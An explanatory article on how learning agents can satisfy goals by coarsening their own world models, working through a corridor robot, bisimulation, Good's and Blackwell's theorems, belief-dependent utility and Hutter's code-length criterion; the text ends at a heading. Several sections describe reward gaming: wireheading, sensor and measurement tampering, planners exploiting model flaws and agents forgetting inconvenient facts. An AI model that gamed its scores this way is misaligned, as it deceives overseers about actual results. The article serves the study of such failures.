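# How learning agents can satisfy goals by coarsening their own world models

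## What a world model is, and what it means to coarsen one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of a system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts the effects of actions. A robot can use one to compare movements before making them, and a game-playing program can use one to look several moves ahead. All world models leave out some details, and usually they should. This becomes a problem when the system also uses the model to measure its own success. If the model omits a detail that separates success from failure, the system cannot distinguish the two, and its score can rise without any improvement in its surroundings. Research on this problem includes mathematical work on idealised agents and experiments with simulated robots and language models.

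### An agent in a corridor

An agent is anything that acts on an environment and gets information back from it. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual set-up as a cycle. The environment sends an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle starts again. Nonzero rewards may be rare. For example, a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The agent's history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far.

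A robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It can step left, step right or stay where it is, and its goal is to stand in cell 4. Each cell's number is painted on the wall, and the robot has a camera. The state is the cell the robot occupies, the observation is the camera image, and the reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else. If dirt on the lens hides the number, the observation no longer shows which state the robot is in. An agent in this situation needs a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in, which it revises as observations arrive.

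A utility function is a more general way to specify what an agent is trying to achieve. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) uses one that assigns every possible history a number between 0 and 1. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, summed over future time steps with a weight on each.

Utilities and rewards govern what an agent does. A neural network's internals are usually shaped by a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient training calculates which small change to each of the network's adjustable parameters would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Because only the loss guides these changes, training can produce parameter settings that lower it in ways the designers would consider cheating.

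### From observations to internal states

"World model" has no agreed definition. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, and notes that the term now covers very different systems, from video generators to planners. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, finds that differing definitions share the idea of an internal representation that captures how the environment behaves and what actions lead to, and so allows prediction.

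LeWorldModel, a system of about 15 million parameters that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on recordings of simulated control tasks, is a typical recent example. It has two parts. The encoder turns a camera frame $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, which is a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels. The predictor takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate $\hat z_{t+1}$ of the next latent state. Part of the loss is the squared distance between that estimate and the latent state that the encoder in fact produces for the next frame:

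$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

Both terms in this expression are internal to the system, because the loss compares the prediction with the encoder's output rather than with the frame itself.

Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) uses line drawings of cylinders to illustrate what an encoder keeps. An encoder can learn to reduce each drawing, with its hundreds or thousands of pixels, to a handful of numbers for height, width, orientation and location. The corridor robot's encoder would ideally reduce each image to the cell's number.

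An encoder is one kind of state map, which is any rule Φ that assigns histories or observations to internal states. The notation comes from Hutter, whose Φ maps the whole history *h* to a state Φ(*h*) and sends histories "not worth being distinguished" to the same state. In chess against a fixed opponent, the current position is enough, so all the sequences of moves that lead to it can share a state. Predicting a moving object requires two consecutive images, because a single image does not show its velocity. The map Φ(*h*) = *h* loses no information, but it is of little use to a learner because histories only get longer and the agent is never in the same state twice.

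Coarsening a world model means replacing its state map with one that gives the same internal state to some situations that used to have different ones. Suppose the robot starts with one internal state per cell. A coarser map might merge cells 3 and 4, which leaves three internal states: {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. The corridor hasn't changed, but the model no longer represents the difference between standing at the goal and standing next to it.

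### Most coarsening is useful

That merger is a bad one, but coarsening is usually what makes a model work at all. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, and so cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. It has to use high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. A driver on a suburban street, for example, need not track every leaf on the trees. Quanta Magazine describes the opposite error, keeping too much detail, as the common one. A system that treats every pixel as equally important may focus on the motion of the leaves and miss the colour of the traffic light.

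An agent can merge states without losing reward if they meet a criterion called bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it this way: two states may share an internal state if every action yields the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of an internal state that records where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper.

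If the corridor also has a lamp that flickers on and off at random, whatever the robot does, the four cells and two lamp settings make eight situations. Merging "lamp on" with "lamp off" passes the test because neither the rewards nor the robot's movements depend on the lamp, and it halves the size of the model. The lamp is the only thing in this corridor that the robot can ignore without loss. Merging cells 3 and 4 fails because their rewards differ. Merging cells 1 and 2 also fails, even though both have reward 0, because a step to the right leads from cell 2 to cell 3 but from cell 1 only to cell 2.

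Whether a model is too coarse depends on the goal, and no coarse model is right for every purpose. If the robot's job were to report whether the lamp is on, merging the lamp-on and lamp-off states, which was harmless before, would be the worst merger available. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a state map derived from the task of opening door A contains only door A and is no help with door B. Hutter's example is that minor nuances in an image are irrelevant when driving a car but make a huge difference to someone buying a painting, who needs to know whether it is an original or a copy.

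### Where a goal gets its score

The corridor robot's goal was to stand in cell 4. There are three places where one could check whether it does.

A goal can be world-directed, meaning that its satisfaction depends on the actual state of the world, here the cell the robot is in. Designers nearly always mean their goals this way. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, accordingly write the designer's true utility as a function of the sequence of world states. But a computer program can't take the world state itself as input. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that never perceive their reward and can only estimate it by experiments, some of them costly. Most systems instead use a substitute for the world state.

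The most common substitute is to score the observations, so the robot gets its reward when the camera image shows a 4. Everitt and Hutter write the agent's utility as a function of its actions and what it perceives, and define misalignment as the expected gap between this utility and the designer's.

The remaining place to evaluate a goal is the agent's internal state. Hibbard illustrates this with his own dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes that they are resting and reasonably happy. He is judging the goal by a mental model inferred from his observations. Hibbard proposed this as a remedy for agents that fake their own observations, arguing that someone who cares about the dogs will want to keep an accurate picture of them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions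 in Reinforcement Learning*, call this scheme a belief-based reward.

LeWorldModel also scores goals internally. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner looks for actions that minimize $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted final latent state. Such a goal is representation-dependent because the score comes from the agent's own internal state. Changing the encoder may change the score even if the robot doesn't move. For example, if the encoder gives cells 3 and 4 the same latent state, a robot in cell 3 whose goal is cell 4 is already at distance zero from it in latent space.

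If the score is a utility attached to each internal state, the robot also needs a rule for assigning a utility to the merged state {3, 4}. Cell 3 is worth 0 and cell 4 is worth 1, so whether the coarser model raises the robot's score depends on how the rule combines these values.

### How a convenient coarse model comes about

Gradient training can produce a coarsened world model. Maes and colleagues note that their prediction loss, used alone, has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every input to the same constant, so the next latent state is always easy to predict. This is called representation collapse. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) removed the loss term that guards against it, and prediction error fell to almost nothing while success at one of four planning tasks fell from 92% to 2%. Training reached this solution because a constant encoder has a low loss,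 without any part of the system weighing the options.

A planner can exploit flaws in an existing model. In these systems, the planner searches many action sequences for the one with the best predicted score, and such a search is good at finding places where the score is wrong. *CARE-WM* (2026) gives a small example with two possible outcomes. Outcome B is next to the goal and outcome A is far from it, but A is closer to the goal in latent space, so the planner selects A. This can happen even if the encoder has not completely merged any states. Hu, Dubost and Zhong (2026) observe in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's position and orientation can remain accurately readable from the latent state while hardly affecting latent distance, and therefore the planner's score.

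Finally, an agent might choose the coarse model because it expects a better score from it. This resembles wireheading, which means raising a reward signal directly without achieving what the signal was meant to track. In a 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can influence what its later self will remember, and could therefore "forget some inconvenient fact" and come to believe that more reward is due. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with one subsystem that aims at accurate beliefs and a second that uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. They call this a straw design and concede that treating the subsystems as separate agents is not very realistic.

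Only this last route involves anything like intention, and much confusion comes from mixing it up with the others. Everitt and colleagues resolve one apparent contradiction by asking what counts as the agent. When a planner cheats its world model, the agent is the planner alone, and the model is part of its environment. They argue that an agent made up of both planner and model has no incentive to tamper with its beliefs. They also suspect that cheating the model is the milder problem, since it usually leaves the system ineffective, whereas other failures can leave it capable and pursuing the wrong goal.

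Researchers can measure collapse directly in a trained network, but a collapsed encoder is not evidence that any agent would choose to deceive itself. They can detect a planner exploiting its model by carrying out its plans and comparing the predicted results with the actual ones. The evidence on deliberate choice consists mainly of formal arguments about idealised agents, and those arguments do not all agree.

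### Coarsening, distortion and sensor tampering

Suppose a locked door keeps the robot in cell 3. The robot can still satisfy its goal, as measured by the score, in several ways without leaving that cell.

Merging cells 3 and 4 coarsens the model. The robot is then in the state {3, 4}, which a generous merging rule counts as success. The model contains no false statement, since the robot is in one of those two cells. A distorted model keeps all four internal states, but the robot assigns a high probability to being in cell 4 when it is in cell 3. A clear view of the painted 3 should correct this distorted belief, provided that the robot still updates on what it sees. The same view would not correct the coarse model, because the state map sends images of a 3 and a 4 to the same state.

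Sensor tampering happens further upstream. The robot hangs a picture of a 4 in front of its camera, and its model can still be fine and accurate. Everitt and colleagues study a simulated agent that can do nearly the same thing. Its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. They also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. They list a real case too, in which an agent that was supposed to grab an object instead placed its hand so that it seemed, to a non-expert human, to be holding it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses the term measurement tampering for the wider family, in which a system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

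Which of these raises the score depends on whether the goal is scored from camera images or from the agent's internal state. If the reward is for images of a 4, a fake picture raises the score immediately. If the reward is based on beliefs, the picture helps only if the model fails to account for it, and a robot that remembers hanging it up has reason to discount it. Coarsening and distortion don't change the camera image, so they can raise the score only when it is computed from the internal state.

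The categories can also overlap. An agent that erases its memory of hanging up the picture has coarsened its state map, because histories with and without the picture now lead to the same internal state. The next time it looks at the wall, it will reason soundly from a faked image to a false belief.

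## When a coarser model raises an agent's score

Merging internal states discards information. If an agent's goal is world-directed, this can't raise the expected utility it can attain, as long as acquiring and using the information took no resources. But when the goal is representation-dependent, the merger can change the score itself, so discarding information may raise it.

### Free information and world-directed goals

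A parcel is behind door A with probability 0.6 and behind door B with probability 0.4. An agent may open one door, and scores 1 if the parcel is there and 0 if it isn't. A label on the wall shows the right door. If the agent's state map keeps the two possible labels apart, the agent can open the right door every time and score 1. If the map sends both labels to the same internal state, the agent has to do the same thing whichever label is shown. It then does best by opening door A, for an expected score of 0.6.

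The general result is Good's theorem, under which an agent that makes a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one that chooses straight away. The statistician I. J. Good proved it in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

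Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the proof. Let $h$ stand for the facts that matter (where the parcel is), $p$ for the possible observations (what the label reads) and $a$ for the available acts, with $a(h)$ as the payoff of act $a$ when $h$ is true. $Cr(hp)$ is the agent's probability that $h$ and $p$ are both true. An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each $p$, while an agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. The theorem is the inequality

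$$\sum_{p}\max_{a}\sum_{h} Cr(hp)\,a(h)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{p}\sum_{h} Cr(hp)\,a(h)$$

The right-hand side uses the single act that is best overall. The left-hand side uses the best act for each observation, which does at least as well there as the single act. Summing over the observations gives the result. For the parcel, the left side is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the right side is 0.6, the larger of 0.6 and 0.4. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. It can't end up with less by choosing the best tax regime for each state separately, because it could always choose the same regime for all of them.

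The guarantee holds even if the label is unreliable. If the label is right 80% of the time, following it gives an expected score of 0.8. If it is right only 55% of the time, following it would give 0.55, so the agent ignores it, opens door A and still expects 0.6. The guarantee applies only to the expected score, so an agent that follows the 80% label will sometimes open the wrong door when it would have got the parcel by not looking.

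David Blackwell's results are more general because they compare any two sources of information. An "experiment" here is any procedure whose outcome depends, perhaps randomly, on the state of the world. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its outcomes from the other's, possibly with added noise, without learning anything more about the world. Tamuz (2026) states the theorem in *The Value and Cost of Information*: one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951) proved in *Comparison of Experiments* that garbling never adds value, and proved the converse for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof of a later extension and removed its restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

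Coarsening is a garbling without noise, because the fine internal state always determines the coarse one. It therefore never improves an agent's performance on a world-directed goal. Conversely, if neither of two state maps is a garbling of the other, each does better than the other for some goal. This is the general reason no coarse model suits every purpose.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that an agent never lowers its expected value by acting on more of its stored observations, so forgetting observations never raises it either.

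Tamuz's notes also explain this graphically. Write $v(q)$ for the best expected payoff available to an agent that assigns probability $q$ to door A. For the parcel, $v(q)$ is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, so its graph is a V with its minimum at 0.5. A perfect label moves the agent's belief from 0.6 to either 1 or 0. These beliefs average 0.6, but $v$ is 1 at both of them and 0.6 at the starting point. A function that bends upwards like this is convex, and $v$ is always convex when the payoffs depend only on the act and the state of the world. Spreading beliefs out while keeping their average the same therefore never lowers the average payoff.

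### The corridor calculation

Good's inequality assumes that the payoffs $a(h)$ are the same on both sides. Blurring the label limits what the agent can do about the parcel, but it doesn't change what finding the parcel is worth. A representation-dependent goal violates this assumption because it assigns payoffs to internal states, so changing the state map also changes the payoffs.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 1. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4 and loses $c$ for each step, so walking there yields $1-3c$. The robot could instead merge all four cells into one internal state and stay put. It would then lose nothing for steps, and its score would be the value the merging rule assigns to the merged state {1, 2, 3, 4}.

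| Merging rule | Score for merging and staying put | Beats walking when | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if any member is a success | 1 | $c > 0$ | 0 |
| Even average of the members | 0.25 | $c > 0.25$ | 0 |
| Success only if all members are | 0 | $c > 1/3$ | 0 |

Under the last rule, the robot has no reason to merge states. Once $c$ exceeds 1/3, the walk takes more from the score than it adds, so a robot with the full four-state model would also stay where it is and score 0.

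Under the averaging rule, the robot stops walking once $1-3c$ falls below 0.25. When $c$ is 0.3, walking would still yield 0.1, but the merged state scores 0.25, so the robot gives up a real gain for a larger fictitious one. When $c$ is above 1/3, walking is no longer worthwhile, so the merger inflates the score without making the robot behave any worse. Under the any-member rule, the robot abandons every worthwhile walk, even when $c$ is close to zero. A planner that measures success by latent distance has much the same problem.

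These figures assume that the robot merges everything. If it can choose what to merge, it does better under averaging by merging only cells 1 and 4. The merged state then scores 0.5, and staying put beats walking once $c$ exceeds 1/6. How much protection averaging gives therefore depends on who chooses which cells to merge.

The excess from coarsening is the score the merging rule gives the merged state minus the situation's true expected value, given everything the agent has observed. Coarsening raises the agent's score more than the best real action does when this excess is larger than that action's net gain. In the corridor, staying put has a true value of 0, so the excess is 1, 0.25 or 0, and the net gain from acting is $1-3c$.

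The condition "given everything the agent has observed" changes the score here. The even average gives each cell a weight of 1/4, but the robot started in cell 1 and hasn't moved. If it took the weights from its own history, cell 1 would get all the weight and the merged state would score 0. So merging the cells and averaging raises the score only if the robot also forgets where it started or uses a scoring rule that doesn't depend on it.

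An even average would be accurate for a robot that starts in a random cell with its camera covered, because it has a 1 in 4 chance of being in cell 4. If this robot can't move, uncovering the camera leaves its expected score at 0.25, since it will see a 4 one time in four. So when the weights match the real probabilities, this robot gains nothing by keeping its camera covered.

Under the other two rules, covering the camera changes the robot's expected score. If the any-member rule counts every cell the robot might be in, the robot scores 1 with the camera covered and expects only 0.25 if it looks, so it prefers not to look. Under the all-members rule, it scores 0 with the camera covered and expects 0.25 if it looks. We can plot each score against the probability of being in cell 4, as in Tamuz's graph. The averaging score is a straight line, and the all-members score is convex because it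 stays at 0 until the probability reaches 1. The any-member score jumps to 1 as soon as the probability is above 0 and then stays flat. The usual argument for information fails for this score because it requires a convex curve.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) concludes that if more information can make an agent worse off in some decision problem, the agent can't be maximising expected utility while updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. This holds for ordinary decision problems, where utility doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. But the utility of a robot with the any-member rule does depend on its beliefs, so the robot can reason about probability without error and still prefer a covered camera.

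### Optimal expectations

Economists have studied belief-dependent utility in people for decades. The best-known model is in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005). It starts from the observation that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects an investment to pay off is happier today, whether or not it does. The trade-off is that people who act on inflated expectations make worse decisions.

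In the two-period version, the agent makes a decision in the first period and consumes the result, $c$, in the second. (This $c$ is consumption, not the cost of a step.) Its well-being is

$$W=\tfrac12\,\hat E[u(c)]+\tfrac12\,E[u(c)]$$

The first term is anticipation, which uses the probabilities the agent believes. The second is the utility the agent will get on average, which uses the true probabilities. The agent makes the decision that is best according to its own beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones that maximize $W$.

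If an agent's score counts anticipation as well as results, a slightly optimistic bias raises it above what accurate beliefs achieve. Suppose an agent with accurate beliefs shifts a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one. Its anticipation rises in proportion to the shift. Its decision also changes, but the original decision was already the best one, so if results vary smoothly with the decision, the loss is proportional only to the square of the shift. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order, and for a small enough bias the gain is always larger.

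For example, suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.5. The agent chooses an effort $a$, and its payoff is $1+a-a^2/2$ if the project succeeds and $-a^2/2$ if it fails. An agent that believes the probability of success is $q$ maximizes the payoff it expects by setting $a=q$.

| Believed probability | Anticipated payoff | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62500 | 0.62500 |
| 0.51 | 0.64005 | 0.62495 |
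| 0.60 | 0.78000 | 0.62000 |

A bias of 0.01 raises anticipation by about 0.015 and lowers results by 0.00005. Making the bias ten times as large multiplies the gain by about ten and the loss by a hundred. This argument covers only small biases, and the level of optimism that maximizes the measure $W$ depends on the problem. In this problem, $W$ is highest when the agent is certain of success, even though it then anticipates 1.5 and gets 0.5 on average.

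The result depends on several assumptions. Anticipation has to count towards well-being. Brunnermeier and Parker show that if it doesn't, accurate beliefs are best, as in the world-directed case. Nothing in the model directly penalises beliefs for being far from reality, so optimism harms the agent only by worsening its decisions. The beliefs are also fixed at the start, and the agent is unaware that they are biased. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the process that sets them as hard-wired and subconscious, so their model doesn't describe someone who decides to believe something pleasant.

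Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that nobody can believe in the impossible. For example, a person can be sure of winning a lottery only if they have a ticket. Under this assumption, the corridor robot couldn't give any probability to cell 4 until it lost the knowledge that it is in cell 1. The agents in Brunnermeier and Parker's model distort probabilities and don't merge states, although the two do suggest a variant in which distortions have to lie on a coarser partition, so that states with similar outcomes get similar distortions.

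In the model's investment problem, agents buy assets that resemble lottery tickets even when those assets lose money on average. In one worked market, the true probability of the good outcome is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of the agents believe it is 0.82 and hold the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against it, so no one holds the accurate belief. The pessimists also fit the theory, because each group is optimistic about its own bet.

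Experiments support part of this. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to recognise patterns, some of which could signal an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at identifying the patterns linked to a shock or loss, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying them more for accuracy helped only where extra effort could reduce the ambiguity. The wishful thinking disappeared when the stakes were monetary gains. If people were wishful because they generally enjoy anticipating good outcomes, they should have been wishful about gains too, so the results better fit a wish to escape anxiety.

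### Avoiding information to protect a belief

Anticipation gives people a reason to believe pleasant things, but not necessarily a reason to avoid information. In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) find that a well-meaning adviser should not always tell the whole truth when the listener's well-being depends directly on their state of mind. In *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026) ask when full information is not best for an agent with some freedom to choose its beliefs. In their model, one part of the agent updates correctly on the evidence and then chooses a belief for a second part, which accepts that belief without question and acts on it.

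If the part of the agent that chooses beliefs can choose any belief, more information never hurts, because choosing a belief is then just another act and Blackwell's theorem applies. If the choice is limited, more information is harmless in every decision problem only if ruling out a possibility never makes a belief unavailable. Brunnermeier and Parker's agents don't meet this condition, because they can't believe in a pleasant possibility once evidence has ruled it out.

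Suppose the robot is in cell 1 or cell 4 with equal probability, can't move, and scores 1 if it is certain of being in cell 4. As long as both cells are possible, it may choose to be certain of cell 4 and score 1. If it looks at the wall, it has an even chance of seeing a painted 1, which forces its score to 0, so looking lowers its expected score from 1 to 0.5. A blurry glimpse that left both cells possible would not lower its expected score.

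An agent that can believe whatever it likes has no use for a coarser model. Coarsening is most useful to an agent that at least gives up beliefs the evidence rules out, because such an agent can protect a belief it likes only by keeping evidence against it out of its model.

### Good reasons to want less detail

An agent with a world-directed goal may also prefer a coarser model for reasons other than inflating its score. In each such case, one of the assumptions behind Good's theorem fails.

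A coarser model most often raises an agent's score because it takes less time, memory or computation to use. Reading the label raises the value of the parcel problem from 0.6 to 1, so it is worth doing only if the resources it uses lower the score by less than 0.4. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* notes that many methods statisticians use to estimate the parameters of random processes leave out part of the experimental evidence because using all of it is too unwieldy.

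Scarce data is a related reason. Good's theorem applies to an agent that already has a probability for everything, whereas a learning system has to estimate its probabilities from experience. If the robot has recorded 80 steps spread evenly over the four cells, it has 20 for each cell. If it also distinguishes lamp-on from lamp-off, it has 10 for each combination of cell and lamp state, and its estimates get noisier for no benefit. Even a distinction that matters a little may not be worth making until the robot has more data, and this is the central difficulty in selecting a state map from limited data.

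Ahmed and Salow give two further exceptions, which are more contested. The first involves a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which an observer can place only to within one position on either side. A bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Before looking, the observer gives each a probability of one half and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer buys "even" and loses. Wherever the hand is, the observer buys the losing bet. Good's proof assumes that the possible observations don't overlap, but these do. A state map gives each situation exactly one internal state, so an agent that can tell which internal state it is in avoids this loss. Some philosophers deny that the loss can occur at all, because they think people can always tell what their evidence is.

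The second exception concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Many of the same people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose one draw from 1 to 100 settles both choices. If the number is above 11, the first choice pays nothing and the second pays \$1 million, whichever option the person takes. If they learn that the number is 11 or lower, the two choices become identical, so they can't keep both preferences. In at least one of the choices, they therefore have reason not to find out whether the number is above 11. Under standard expected utility theory, this pair of preferences is irrational, but some decision theorists defend it, and Ahmed and Salow don't take a side.

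The remaining reason is that other people can react to the agent's looking. Good's theorem requires that looking doesn't affect anything the outcome depends on, and in games it often does. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Brian Skyrms with pointing out that the guarantee breaks down when an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is betting on. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on the parcel for 0.5 each, and a ticket pays 1 if it names the right door. An agent that hasn't seen the label buys door A and expects a profit of 0.1. If the bookmaker refuses to deal with anyone who has looked, looking costs the agent that 0.1. The loss comes from the bookmaker knowing that the agent looked, since an agent that could look in secret would make 0.5.

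## Choosing a state map that keeps what matters

An agent that learns its own state map needs a way to compare candidates that doesn't favour a map just for keeping less. In feature reinforcement learning, Hutter compares maps by code length. The agent picks the map that gives the shortest combined record of its rewards and the internal states it uses to predict them. A blind map shortens the record of states but usually lengthens the record of rewards.

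### Scoring a map by code length

A sequence compresses well if a model predicts it well, so the compressed length measures how good the predictions are. For $n$ symbols, each drawn independently from $m$ possible values, Hutter uses

$$CL = nH+\frac{m-1}{2}\log n$$

with logarithms to base 2. $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits that each symbol needs. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a symbol that never changes. The other term pays for stating how often each value occurs. Each frequency takes only half of $\log n$ bits, because $n$ samples can't pin it down more closely than to about $1/\sqrt n$.

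A map Φ turns the agent's history into internal states $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$. Its cost is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi)=CL(s\mid a)+CL(r\mid s,a)+CL(\Phi)$$

The state code $CL(s\mid a)$ treats each state as depending only on the previous state and action. The reward code $CL(r\mid s,a)$ is short if the states predict the rewards well. $CL(\Phi)$ penalizes complicated maps, which breaks ties between maps that agree on the history so far but would differ on longer ones. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) had used only the state and reward codes.

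To search for a good map, the algorithm either splits one state into two or coarsens the map by merging two states into one. It keeps a change that lowers the cost and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that raises it.

With a single internal state, the state code has zero length because the state never changes. The penalty for this map comes from the reward code. Φ can group histories in any way, but it can't change the rewards the environment sends, so all of them must be encoded without any information from the state about which comes next.

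### Hutter's coin-flip example

At each step, the agent sees a fair coin flip $o_t$, which is 0 or 1, and gets the reward $r_t=2o_{t-1}+o_t$. The reward is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on the last two flips. There is only one action, so the agent can only predict. Hutter compares maps that keep different numbers of flips, leaves out the map penalty, and lets the reward depend only on the current state.

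The blind map needs no bits to code states. The four rewards occur equally often, so each takes two bits, for a total of $2n+1.5\log n$. A map that keeps only the latest flip needs one bit per step for the state and one for the reward, since the latest flip leaves two rewards possible. Its total is $2n+4\log(n/2)$. A map that keeps the last two flips also needs one bit per step for the state, because each state has two equally likely successors, but none for the reward, which the state determines. Its total is $n+12\log(n/4)$.

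For 1,000 steps, the code lengths in bits are:

| Flips remembered | State code | Reward code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2015 | 2015 |
| 1 | 1009 | 1027 | 2036 |
| 2 | 1048 | 48 | 1096 |
| 3 | 1195 | 84 | 1279 |

The map that remembers two flips is the correct choice, and it scores best by a wide margin. Remembering a third flip adds 183 bits without predicting anything new. Without the reward code, the blind map would rank first at zero bits, and each remembered flip would make the result worse.

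Even with the reward code included, the blind map can score best if the history is short. By these formulas, it does so from 9 to 24 observations, and the two-flip map overtakes it at 25. These thresholds are rough because the formulas leave out constant terms. An agent with 20 observations can't yet estimate the frequencies that a finer map needs, but more data reverses the choice.

### What the state code adds and what it costs

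The same calculation works for the corridor. Suppose the robot takes 1,000 steps left or right at random, staying put when it hits an end wall, and spends equal time in each cell. The reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere.

| State map | State code | Reward code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 360 | 9 | 369 |
| {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 294 | 512 | 806 |
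| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0 | 816 | 816 |

The full map does best on this criterion, and merging cell 3 with the goal does hardly better than merging all the cells into one state. But if the rewards came from the robot's internal state, the criterion would not guard against such merging. Under the any-member rule, a one-state robot would get a reward of 1 at every step, and the whole record would take about 5 bits.

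Hutter's criterion has its own weakness, which appears if the agent plays the parcel game from the previous section repeatedly, opening doors at random while it learns. The label varies unpredictably from round to round, so keeping it lengthens the state code by about 0.97 bits per round and shortens the reward code by the same amount. These changes cancel, but the map with the label has a longer total code because the code must include more frequencies. The criterion therefore discards a perfectly reliable label, however long the game lasts. Without the label, an agent can score only 0.6 per round instead of 1.

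Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, also object to the state code, arguing that it ignores reward and so gives no information by itself about long-term reward. Their version keeps only the reward code and the map penalty. This is the right fix for the parcel game, because within a few rounds the label shortens the reward code by more than it adds to the map penalty.

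The same change does harm in the corridor. The map {1, 2, 3}, {4} has the shortest reward code, at 9 bits. The reward depends only on whether the robot is at the goal, so distinguishing cell 1 from cell 3 doesn't shorten the reward code. A robot with this map can recognise the goal but can't tell how far away it is. The problem does show up in the state code, because a step to the right from {1, 2, 3} reaches the goal only a third of the time, and recording which times takes 344 bits.

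Hutter also proposes an improved cost function, because the original probably penalises large state spaces too heavily. It measures how probable the rewards are given the actions alone, summing over every state sequence that could have produced them. But this removes the actual labels from the calculation, so it also fails on the parcel game. Hutter leaves open whether it is the right criterion.

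### Bisimulation as a distance

Bisimulation, the test that let the robot ignore the lamp, covers both of the things the corridor robot needs to know, because it compares next states as well as rewards. An exact match is too strict for an agent working from estimates, so researchers turn the test into a distance. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, study the version for an agent that follows a fixed policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions:

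$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=|r_i^\pi-r_j^\pi|+\gamma\,W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s_i),P^\pi(\cdot\mid s_j)\big)$$

Here $r_i^\pi$ is the expected reward in state $s_i$ under the policy, and $P^\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later differences less weight. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. The distance between states used here is $d_\pi$ itself, so the definition is recursive.

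Suppose a robot in a corridor always steps right, with γ = 0.9. Cells 3 and 4 have different rewards and the same next cell, so they are 1 apart. Cells 2 and 3 have the same reward, but their next cells are 3 and 4, so they are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 apart. Likewise, cells 1 and 2 are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 apart. A state's value is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there, and the distance between two states is always at least the difference between their values. Merging states that are close together therefore adds little error to the agent's value estimates.

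### When every observed reward is the same

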